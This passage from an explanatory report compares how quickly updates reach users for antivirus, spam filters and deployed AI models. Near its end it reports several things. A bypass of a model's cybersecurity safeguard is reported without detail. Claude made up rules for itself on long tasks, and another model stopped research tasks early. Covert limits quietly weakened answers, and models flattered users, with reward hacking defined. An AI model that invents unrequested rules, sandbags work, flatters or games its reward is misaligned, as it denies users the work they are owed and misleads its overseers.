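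The case against waiting is that attackers move fast. Palo Alto Networks (2024), while promoting its own faster products, says organisations take an average of six days to respond to an incident, while attackers begin taking data within hours. If that is roughly right, a rule that arrives 48 hours late may only reveal a theft that has already happened. Meyers also told Congress that attackers were doing damage sooner after breaking in, but gave no measurements. The 2026 tests on Firefox patches, in which a model built its first exploit in under an hour, suggest that attackers may also need less time to prepare.

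Besides the attacker's speed after breaking in, the harm from staging depends on how many machines meet the new threat while waiting for the detection rule, and on how many of those attacks the rule would have stopped. A three-hour delay will rarely matter if an attacker is working slowly through a list of twenty companies, but it could matter a great deal if malware is arriving in millions of emails that morning.

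The harm from a delayed update is harder to see than the harm from a crash. The failure of CrowdStrike's update was widely known within hours. To show that staging had caused a break-in, investigators would have to establish that the vendor had already finished a rule that would have blocked the attack, and that the staged rollout had not yet reached the machine. Victims often don't know whether such a rule was finished in time, and vendors have little reason to publish that information. Vendors and regulators may therefore give too much weight to crashes when they choose a rollout schedule.

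The earlier break-even calculation gives a rough idea of how much delay is reasonable. Meyers said that CrowdStrike had released 10 to 12 updates a day since it began using them, and that its validator had been in place for over a decade. Ten years at 11 a day comes to about 40,000 updates, and Meyers knew of no earlier one that had failed like this. A rough estimate of the chance of such a failure is therefore 1 in 40,000 per update, though this is only an order of magnitude because the real number of updates may have been lower.

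If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, staging is worthwhile as long as the delay leads to break-ins on fewer than one machine in 40,000, or about 210 of 8.5 million machines per update. Very few detection rules could prevent that many break-ins in an hour or two, so a short first stage is worthwhile even if failures happen only once in ten years.

But a break-in often costs far more than a crash, because the intruder can steal data or move on to the company's other computers. If a break-in costs 100 times as much, the limit falls to about two break-ins per update. A delay of an hour or two probably stays within that limit for most rules. A delay of 48 hours for every rule on every machine might not, particularly for a large organisation that attackers target often.

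The calculation includes only disasters like the one in July 2024. The case for staging is stronger when it also includes smaller faults, such as a rule that blocks a harmless program at a few companies, which are much more common, and the losses of people who weren't CrowdStrike's customers, such as passengers whose flights were cancelled. The harm from a bad update also grows when many organisations use the same product, because they all fail at once and compete for the same technicians.

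### Protection from the cloud

Many antivirus products can protect a machine from a new threat before the update for it arrives. When the program finds a file it doesn't recognise, it sends a fingerprint of the file, or some details about it, to the vendor's servers. The servers compare these with the newest information and reply that the file is safe, harmful or unknown. Some products can hold the file for a few seconds until the reply arrives. If analysts identify a new virus at noon, a machine that queries the servers at 12:01 can block it, even if the signature doesn't reach the machine until the evening.

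A cloud lookup like this makes staging less risky, because a machine waiting for local content still has some protection. If lookups stopped 90% of the attacks that a new signature would stop, a 12-hour wait for the signature would leave a machine about as exposed as a 1.2-hour wait without lookups. The 90% is a made-up figure, and the true share depends on the product and the kind of attack.

Cloud lookups also help vendors correct errors. If a signature flags a harmless file as malicious, the vendor may be able to correct the verdict on its servers without waiting for a new signature to reach every machine. Microsoft says it can mitigate problems with Defender's daily updates through the cloud "in minutes".

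The speed is also a danger. A verdict on a server can apply to every connected machine as soon as it changes, so a wrong one can block a harmless program on all of them at once, just as an unstaged signature can. The vendor could avoid this by first giving the new verdict to a small share of the machines that query the server, but the rest would lose some of the early protection. And if the wrong verdict disables a machine's network connection, as McAfee's signature did, the machine can't query the server again to get the corrected verdict.

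A lookup can help only if the program sends a query, and an attack that uses a trusted Windows tool or runs entirely in memory may never present an unfamiliar file to trigger one. The servers may also have no information yet, so the machine has to rely on its local rules. Those rules have to be fairly good, because they determine which activity is suspicious enough to send.

Microsoft recommends keeping local content up to date because it protects a machine even when the cloud service isn't available. An isolated server in a factory or hospital depends entirely on that content. Microsoft also suggests that organisations apply daily updates less often to critical servers, to protect them from faulty updates. If such a server is also cut off from the internet, it waits longest for new rules and has no cloud protection in the meantime.

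## Spam filters and content moderation

Spam filters and moderation systems mostly run on a platform's own servers, so an operator can change them without waiting for users to download an update. A new rule can protect everyone within minutes. If it takes longer, the operator has usually chosen to test the rule first or to start with only some users.

### Rules, fingerprints and classifiers

Platforms filter with hand-written rules, lists of fingerprints and trained classifiers, and some of these are quicker to update than others.

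A rule combines several signals and specifies an action. In an example from *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011), Facebook moves a message containing a link to the receiver's spam folder if one classifier scores the message above 0.41 for signs of a fake account and another scores it above 0.74 for bad links.

A fingerprint is a short code, computed from a file, that lets a platform recognise copies of the file. Sullivan (2017) describes how Facebook compared every uploaded photo with fingerprints from NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse images. Adding a fingerprint to a list requires no new software or model training, so it can take effect as fast as the servers can copy the list. Deciding that a file belongs on the list usually takes longer than distributing its fingerprint.

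A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score new ones. It is normally the slowest part of a filter to update, because someone has to collect the examples, train the model and check the result. Facebook could load a finished model into running servers without restarting them, and some of its classifiers kept learning from new data while in use.

Platforms began building special systems for spam-fighting rules because ordinary software releases were too slow. At Twitter, reacting to a spam attack used to take hours or days because engineers had to change, test and deploy code. Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* reports that the company's rule system cut this to minutes. Facebook's *Fighting spam with Haskell* reports that by 2015 the company was sending each new rule to every server as soon as an engineer added it to the shared code.

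Facebook's main automatic safeguard in that system was a type check, which rejects rules with errors such as comparing a number with a piece of text. A type check can't detect a rule that blocks the wrong people. To catch those rules, engineers relied on testing them against real data as they wrote them.

Smaller platforms can now do much the same. Discord, a chat service, has released its rule system, Osprey, as free software through the non-profit ROOST. ROOST advertises rules that "take effect in minutes", and Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* describes safety teams deploying them without engineers. Discord runs thousands of rules this way, and they cover 400 million user actions a day, according to daily.dev's *Discord open sources Osprey safety rules engine*. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that the social network Bluesky writes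 22 rules a month in Osprey, up from 13 with its earlier tools. Bluesky's first set of automated rules took more than 100,000 actions a day against posts or accounts. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean about 1,000 mistakes a day.

Some protection doesn't need a new release. Facebook's system counted things such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, and updated the counts within 10 to 15 milliseconds. An existing rule that used those counts could block a new campaign as soon as its link became suspiciously common. Staging new rules doesn't slow this protection, but counting links won't help against a campaign that uses a different link in every message.

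### A campaign that ends before the rollout does

Suppose an operator has a rule ready against a spam campaign, and the campaign's volume halves every three hours from then on. The operator releases the rule on the earlier four-ring schedule, which takes 72 hours to reach everyone.

Three-quarters of the remaining messages go out in the first six hours, when the rule covers only 1% of users. Almost all the rest go out between hours 6 and 24, when it covers 10%. By the time the rule covers half of users, only 0.4% of the messages are still to come. The staged rollout therefore blocks about 3.4% of the remaining messages, while an immediate release would block all of them.

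The result depends on how long the campaign lasts. The table compares the 72-hour schedule with one that gives the rule to 1% of users for an hour and then to everyone.

| Time for the campaign's volume to halve | Blocked with the 72-hour schedule | Blocked with one hour at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 3.4% | 80% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 97% |
| 1 week | 83% | more than 99% |

A slow rollout is tolerable for a rule against a scam that has been going around for months, but it is hardly better than not releasing the rule when the campaign will be over by tomorrow.

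In April 2026, attackers sent fake notices about workplace misconduct to more than 35,000 users at 13,000 organisations, in waves over three days, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2026). If the messages had been spread evenly over 72 hours, a filter rule ready in the first minute but released on the 72-hour schedule would have blocked only about 36% of them.

Email operators can remove a message after delivering it, so a filtering rule that arrives late can still be useful. Microsoft calls its version of this zero-hour auto purge. It reduces the harm from a staged rollout's delay when people haven't opened the message yet, but it can't help someone who has already followed the link. In the April campaign, the fake sign-in page captured the tokens that keep a user logged in, which let the attackers into the account without the password. The purge also lets a faulty rule remove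 legitimate mail that people have already received.

Delay does more harm on services where people reply within seconds. Stein and colleagues observe that email users may check their inbox only a few times a day, which leaves some time to classify a message, whereas people used Facebook more like a chat.

Some attacks also grow instead of fading. In one phishing attack on Facebook, the attackers started with a few accounts and used each stolen account to send more phishing messages. The volume grew exponentially until the system detected the attack in its eighth hour. The system immediately applied a first response, which it later improved. Such an attack spreads much like the worms described earlier, so delaying the response multiplies the number of victims.

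Stein and colleagues conclude that when responding to an attack, "Done is often better than perfect." They prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If these rates apply to the affected users, the earlier response produces 20 false positives and the later one produces 1,000.

This is persuasive only if a rule's mistakes are confined to messages that resemble the attack, but a badly written rule can also match unrelated messages. Facebook was checking 25 billion actions a day in 2011, about a fifth of which posted or changed something. A rule that wrongly blocked one in 10,000 of those posts and changes would make 500,000 mistakes a day, however small the attack was.

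### What spammers learn from a partial release

Spammers often test whether their messages get through before sending them widely. Stein and colleagues call these test messages "attack canaries". A staged release makes the tests more useful to the spammer.

Suppose a spammer controls 100 receiving accounts, scattered at random among the platform's users. When 1% of users have a new rule, there is a 63% chance that it covers at least one of these accounts. When 10% have it, it covers about ten. If the spammer sends the same message to all 100 and only 90 copies arrive, a new rule is probably being rolled out. The old message still reaches most users, so the spammer can keep sending it while using the ten blocked accounts to test new wording. The spammer may have a version that avoids the rule by the time it reaches everyone.

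The spammer can still run the same experiments after an immediate release, but the old message no longer works by then. The danger is similar to attackers studying a security patch during its rollout, except that a spammer doesn't need to see the rule itself.

Operators can make the tests less informative by choosing a new random group for each rule, so that a spammer can't use the same few accounts as a permanent early warning. The group should consist of users rather than messages, because a spammer could get past a rule that applies to a random 10% of messages by sending everything twice. Facebook also let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else. This fools a spammer who checks only the sending account, but not one who also controls some of the recipients.

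Rules that are hard to evade can stay effective longer during a slow release. When Facebook filtered phishing messages by their text, attackers disguised the text with punctuation and images. When Facebook also filtered by the sending internet addresses, attackers had to send through networks of hijacked computers, which are harder to set up quickly.

### When the rule is wrong

At 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, began to quarantine legitimate messages as phishing because of an error in an updated rule for links. Microsoft had written the rule to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) gives the end of the incident as 14:00 UTC on 12 February, just over seven and a half days later.

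The anti-phishing rule flagged thousands of legitimate web addresses, and users of Exchange Online and Microsoft Teams had trouble opening links, according to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). Administrators received false warnings that someone had clicked on a malicious link. Microsoft didn't disclose how many users were affected. It traced the fault to a logic error in a system for detecting new phishing campaigns, and further bugs in its security signature systems delayed the rollback.

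After withdrawing a bad filter rule, the operator still has to find and deliver the messages that the rule caught. Some, such as invoices or job offers, may be useless if they arrive a week late. Microsoft was still confirming the release of the last few messages when it closed the incident.

Staging would have limited the number of mailboxes affected if someone had noticed the error while the ring was still small. Such an error is harder to notice than a crash, because people don't usually know about an email that never arrived. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* claimed during the incident that most of those affected still didn't know. An operator who waits for complaints from 1% of users could easily finish the rollout before enough people complain.

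Machine-learning models, like hand-written rules, can cause errors of this kind. IBTimes UK also lists a May 2025 case in which a machine-learning model in Exchange Online marked mail from Gmail accounts as spam. In September 2026 another Microsoft filter, Safe Links, blocked links from Google's search results because of an incorrect security classification. When Mynavi News' *Microsoft DefenderがGoogle検索リンクを誤ってブロックする不具合* (2026) covered the problem, Microsoft was correcting it but had given no completion date.

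The operator could catch some of these errors by requiring a person to approve any update that starts blocking a very widely used website or mail service, such as Google or Gmail. It couldn't exempt such services altogether, because attackers also send mail from Gmail.

A rough calculation shows how much staging is justified by the risk of a bad rule. Suppose the fading campaign is sending 10,000 messages an hour when the rule is ready, with about 43,000 still to come. Suppose also that one rule in 100 is badly wrong, that a bad rule hides a million legitimate messages if it goes to all users at once, and that testing rules on 1% of users for an hour reveals 80% of the bad ones.

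The hour lets through about 8,800 extra spam messages and saves an average of about 7,900 legitimate ones. This is worthwhile if losing a legitimate message is slightly worse than receiving a spam message, and most people would probably say it is much worse. The full 72-hour schedule lets through another 33,000 spam messages and saves at most about 2,000 more legitimate ones, so it makes sense only if losing a legitimate message is at least 16 times as bad as receiving a spam message. That may well be true if the spam is an advert for watches, but probably not if it is an attempt to steal passwords.

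### Trying a rule without enforcing it

Operators can also test a rule in a log-only trial, sometimes called shadow mode. The rule runs on real messages and logs the ones it would have blocked, without blocking any. Reviewers then check a sample of the logged messages and count how many are legitimate.

The simplest result of a trial is the number of matches. If the engineers expected a rule to match 10,000 messages an hour and it matches three million, they can withdraw it without reading any of them. To find smaller errors, reviewers have to read some of the matches. If they check 300 at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the matches are wrong, by the same arithmetic used earlier for crashes.

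A log-only trial can cover all users at once, since it doesn't block anything. In the example campaign, the rule would collect 300 matches in less than two minutes. If it ran only for the first 1% of users, that would take about five hours, and more than two-thirds of the remaining spam would have gone out by then. With all users covered, reading the matches takes longer than collecting them. At ten seconds per match, one person would need 50 minutes and ten people would need five.

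The trial loses about as much protection as a first ring of equal length. An hour of logging followed by an immediate release blocks 79% of the remaining spam, compared with 80% for an hour at 1%. Logging also gives the operator a hundred times as many matches and wrongly blocks nobody during the test. Spammers can't detect the trial, because their messages all arrive.

If the operator keeps recent messages, it can avoid most of the delay by testing the new rule on yesterday's mail. The test may take only minutes, and it shows how the rule treats ordinary messages from before the campaign. Similarly, testing a new fingerprint against photos that users have already uploaded would reveal a harmless picture added to the list by mistake.

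A log-only trial should reveal an error like Microsoft's faulty link rule, because the rule matched thousands of legitimate addresses. But a trial wouldn't have exposed the separate bugs that delayed the rollback. Engineers would have had to practise withdrawing a rule to find those.

Like a short canary test, a short trial can miss month-end mail such as payslips. Users can't appeal against a decision that the platform hasn't enforced, so reviewers have to judge each match without hearing from the sender. They may get it wrong, particularly if the message is a joke or in a language they don't know well. Reading private messages also intrudes on the people who wrote them, so a platform may have to rely on counts of matches or on mail that users have already reported.

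Facebook's holdout groups let engineers keep testing a rule without making most users wait for it. The system applied the rule to nearly everyone it affected but suppressed the action for a small group, so engineers could compare the two. For example, if a classifier labelled a friend request unwanted but someone in the holdout group still received it, engineers could see whether that person rejected it.

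With a 1% holdout, a spam rule protects 99% of users immediately and still provides a comparison, but a bad rule also reaches 99% of users immediately. A sensible sequence for an urgent rule would be a quick test on stored messages, a few minutes of logging to check the number of matches, and then a release to everyone except the holdout group.

### Harm that a reversal can't undo

A platform can return a message from the spam folder, but it can't make people forget a video of a violent attack, and viewers may have saved copies and posted them elsewhere. If the number of people who have seen the video doubles every hour, a three-hour delay lets eight times as many see it. Releasing a fingerprint for such a video in stages makes little sense, because anyone outside the first ring can keep uploading it, and a log-only trial would let every copy through.

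The platform can instead hide matching uploads from the start and have people check them afterwards. If the fingerprint is wrong, users get their videos back a few hours later. This delay does harm when the wrongly hidden video is news footage that people need that day, but usually less harm than letting the attack video spread.

Wrongful bans call for more caution. Restoring a small shop's account doesn't make up for the sales it lost or the messages its owner couldn't answer while the account was closed. When an image matched NCMEC's list, Facebook disabled the account at once and sent the image and the user's details to NCMEC, whose staff might then take the case to the police. A false match could therefore do even more serious harm, by starting an investigation that would continue after the user got the account back.

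How quickly a rule is released should therefore depend on the action it takes as well as on the threat. A new rule could start hiding suspicious messages for everyone within minutes, but close accounts only after a log-only trial or with a person's approval. Facebook's rules could also require a user to pass an extra login check, which stops many attackers and takes a genuine user perhaps a minute. Accounts left open in the meantime may send more spam, but few people will see it if the hiding rule works.

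## Updates to deployed AI models

Most commercial AI models, like spam filters, run on the operator's own servers, so users can receive a repair without downloading anything. But an AI service has several layers of software and data, and the time a repair takes depends mainly on which layer the operator has to change.

### Four places to make a repair

The outermost layer is the system prompt, written instructions that the operator adds to a conversation before the user's words. The operator can edit it to change the tone or length of answers, or steer the model away from a subject. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, on 16 April 2026. The line instructed the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, this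 made the model worse at programming, and engineers removed the line on 20 April.

The next layer consists of classifiers, smaller models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. If a request looks dangerous, the classifier blocks it or sends it to a less capable model. Operators can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, but this takes longer than editing a prompt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "several weeks" of work on one classifier. The company rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

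Serving software sends each request to a server, runs the model on its chips and turns the results into text. A fault in this software can spoil a model's answers even when the model hasn't changed. If the fault causes obvious errors, engineers can often fix it quickly. *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records that on 27 November 2026 Anthropic posted a notice about errors in its Fable 5.2 model at 10:34 UTC and announced a fix at 10:40. Security flaws in the surrounding software can also be quick to fix. OpenAI says that in 2025 it took one business day to fix holes that a US government testing centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

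The innermost layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model knows and how it tends to behave. Changing them requires more training and then wide testing, because training away one fault can affect unrelated behaviour. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with a version that flattered users less and gave shorter answers. The new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, although still fewer than the August model, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on a set of hard health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

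OpenAI published those results with the update, so it released the new version knowing about the errors. A canary release helps with faults that the operator doesn't know about, but it can't show whether less flattery is worth the extra mistakes.

An operator that still has acceptable older weights can return to them quickly, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. But if the older model has the same fault, the operator needs a forward fix, which takes longer in this layer than in any other.

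### Hiding a fault without removing it

Because prompts are much quicker to change than weights, operators often use a prompt to suppress a fault in the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The word became even more common in later models, and investigators eventually traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin".

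OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the model then in use mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also corrected the training process, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the goblin habit even without the Nerdy personality. Engineers therefore added an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, discouraging the model from mentioning goblins. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

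The instruction helps only people whose software includes it. A developer who sends requests straight to the model with a different prompt still gets the original behavior. Hiding a fault also reduces complaints about it, so the operator has less evidence of how serious it is and less reason to hurry with the real repair.

Hiding a fault instead of fixing it matters more when the fault is a dangerous ability. A classifier can block a request for help with a cyberattack, but the model behind it can still provide that help, so anyone who finds a form of the request that the classifier doesn't recognise may get an answer. Anthropic therefore also trains its models to refuse such requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

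A temporary fix outside the model, such as an extra instruction or filter, is much better than leaving users with the fault for months. The operator can keep track of the underlying fault by regularly testing the model without that fix.

In November 2026, Anthropic was relying on a temporary fix for a fault in Claude, which sometimes made up rules for itself during long tasks and kept following them after they had stopped being useful. The company recommended asking Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. It said it was working on a correction for future versions but gave no date (Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026)).

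A separate problem appeared in tests of another model, Mythos 5.2, which stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Changing its instructions and the software that manages its work could reduce these early stops. Correcting the weights may take longer, because Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

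### The routing error of August 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the serving software.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

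Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September. They finished rolling it out to Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud on 16 September, and to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, on 18 September. On Anthropic's own platform, the correction lag included 30 days before the first deployment and up to 12 days after it. Anthropic doesn't explain how much of that wait was deliberate staging. Engineers may have needed some of it to adapt and check the fix on different kinds of hardware.

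The completion date is also a poor guide to the mean rollout delay. If 90% of requests had the fix on the first day and the rest got it on the twelfth, the mean would be 1.2 days, but if the rollout was even, it would be six days. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), fits the shorter figure better. On 9 September, a week before the rollout was complete, the company wrote that the error had lasted until 4 September and that it had rolled out a fix. Unless that announcement was premature, most users had the fix almost at once.

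Most of the trouble came after 29 August, six days before the fix, so six days is a reasonable value for L, the time taken to find the fault and build a repair. With a mean delay of 1.2 days, the earlier formula implies that staging everything is worthwhile if it catches more than 17% of faults early. With a mean delay of six days, it has to catch more than half.

### Why the checks missed it

Anthropic's usual benchmark tests, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small canary groups did not reveal the decline that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could do well on a test while giving worse answers along the way. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users hadn't reported. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random.

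The routing error was hard to detect partly because it affected few requests at first. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of answers are normally poor, and that this rises to 25% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of poor answers rises only from 5% to 5.16%. By the earlier rule of thumb, the operator would have to grade about 300,000 answers in each group to notice. With 16% misrouted, the share rises to 8.2%, and about 1,000 answers per group would be enough.

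The error stayed small for 24 days, until an unrelated change made it much worse, so a longer wait between rollout stages wouldn't have solved the problem. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change, which had seemed routine.

The second fault had more obvious symptoms. From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. Engineers reversed it on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters. Such a test could probably catch the same fault very quickly in a canary, because those characters should almost never appear in English answers.

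Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. This should shorten detection time, which accounted for much more of the delay than the rollout did.

### A repair that exposed another bug

The third fault came from a repair. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and chooses one of the likely tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most likely token when the model was set to always choose it, and they added a workaround for that case.

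The engineers later found an underlying cause. Different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token had the highest probability. On 26 August 2025, the engineers deployed code that corrected the mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the problem.

But the workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Without the workaround, these errors reached users.

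This is a good reason to stage repairs. The new code fixed the intended fault, so engineers could easily have argued for releasing it to everyone immediately. An old workaround can make such a repair especially risky, because the engineers may no longer know everything the workaround prevents.

Staging would have helped only if someone had noticed the bug in an early ring. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. A canary on one model or one kind of chip might never have triggered the bug. Real traffic on every combination of model and hardware would have been a better test, but engineers would also have needed a measure that could distinguish the bug from ordinary variation.

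Engineers rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. The second rollback came eight days later because they didn't know which models had the fault. They also rolled the code back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they couldn't reproduce the problem there.

The final fix replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The exact method had once been too slow, but the engineers found during the investigation that it no longer was.

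### Users who don't get the repair

Companies that build products on an AI model often choose a fixed version so that the model their software relies on doesn't change. They get a repair to the weights only if they switch to a newer version, which may mean testing their whole product again. Choosing a fixed version doesn't protect them from faults in the serving software, as users of Sonnet 4 found in August 2025. But they get repairs to that software without switching, because the operator runs it for all versions.

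Operators eventually retire old versions, which forces the remaining users to move. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and generally retires models two generations behind the newest (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). For people who prefer the old model, retirement works like the last stage of a long rollout. Some users objected that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. They may be right for their own purposes, since a new model can lack the old one's faults but have new ones.

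Customers who buy a model through another company's cloud platform may also wait longer for a fix. In 2025 the routing fix reached Bedrock two days after Anthropic's own platform. But the routing error had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, compared with 16% on Anthropic's platform, and the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. Much like users in a late rollout ring, these customers got the fix later but were less exposed to the faults.

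The problem is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can release a corrected version but can't change or withdraw the copies that people already have. Other developers may also have built modified models from the faulty weights. The people running these copies can also leave out the recommended prompt or classifier.

Testing before release is worth a longer wait for downloadable models, because the developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, where it can still make changes, and publish the weights after some weeks of real use. People who want to run the model themselves would have to wait, but the developer could fix any fault that appears during those weeks before publishing the weights.

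### Repairs and suspensions in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repaired deployed models at each of these layers. They usually published the date they released a repair, but not the date the last user received it.

| Problem | Layer changed | Began | Repair released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Product setting | 4 March | 7 April |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | Product software | 26 March | 10 April |
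| Claude Code's prompt limited answers too strictly | System prompt | 16 April | 20 April |
| Fable 5 secretly limited some AI research | Safeguards | 9 June | 10 June |
| A technique bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards | Classifier | Known by 12 June | 1 July |
| Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions | Classifier | 9 June | 7 August, in part |
| GPT-6 Luna's answers were too long and flattering | Weights | 7 October | 29 October |

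In at least one of these cases, deciding what to do took longer than the release. Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long waits could make the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After 34 days, the company reversed the change.

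The lost-reasoning bug appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour. It went unnoticed through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, so anyone running an older version presumably still had the bug.

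Anthropic responded by promising "soak periods" (another name for bake time) and gradual rollouts for any change that could make Claude less intelligent. It also said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public. This could be just as valuable, since a canary release to staff can't reveal a bug that the staff version suppresses.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards, while a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way round one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop foreign nationals from using either model. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying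 Fable 5*, 2026).

A suspension protects everyone from a fault while engineers fix it, but legitimate users lose the service. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass was a poor reason to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, although Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The government had to act before the fuller review, when it was less clear how much the bypass allowed.

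Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer. They were promised access as quickly as possible but given no date.

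The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this and planned to refine the classifier later. It had taken the same approach to biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost every question blocked. In the company's tests, the update on 7 August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. By then, users had been subject to the broader filter for about 40 days, not counting the suspension.

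Releasing a crude safeguard to everyone and improving it afterwards avoids the usual delay in protection, but people whose harmless requests are blocked have to wait for the correction. This is easier to justify when the system sends a blocked request to an older model, which is in effect a rollback for that one request, than when it refuses to answer. The rollback doesn't help much if the older model can't do the work, and professional biology research remained blocked after the August update.

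Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar correction in cybersecurity, with 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much the classifier improved at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable 5 to stop people from using the model to develop competing AI systems, and expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the company's technical documentation, quoted by Willison (2026), the limits would make the model less effective without informing the user. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June after protests. It told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

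If a safeguard works in secret, people it wrongly affects can't report the mistake, because they see only a poor answer. The operator then takes longer to detect the mistake, however quickly it can release a correction. The secrecy also made later faults harder to interpret. In November, when Claude left long tasks unfinished, some users suspected deliberate sabotage. Anthropic denied this and asked them for session identifiers so it could investigate each case.

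## Repairing a reward model

Sometimes a fault in a model's weights comes from the reward that developers used to train it. Retraining with the same reward would bring the fault back, so the developers have to repair the reward first, which adds time to what is already the slowest kind of AI repair.

### How a score steers training

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which answer they prefer. They then train the reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

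1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%.

During training, the AI system writes several answers to each question and the reward model scores them, so nobody has to read them. The training program then adjusts the system's weights to make the above-average answers more likely. If the reward model slightly overrates some feature, answers with that feature score above average a little more often, and each round of training makes the feature more common. The system also moves towards answers unlike any that people compared, for which the reward model's scores are least reliable.

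The score can therefore keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. They often call it reward hacking when the system gets high scores in a way the developers didn't intend.

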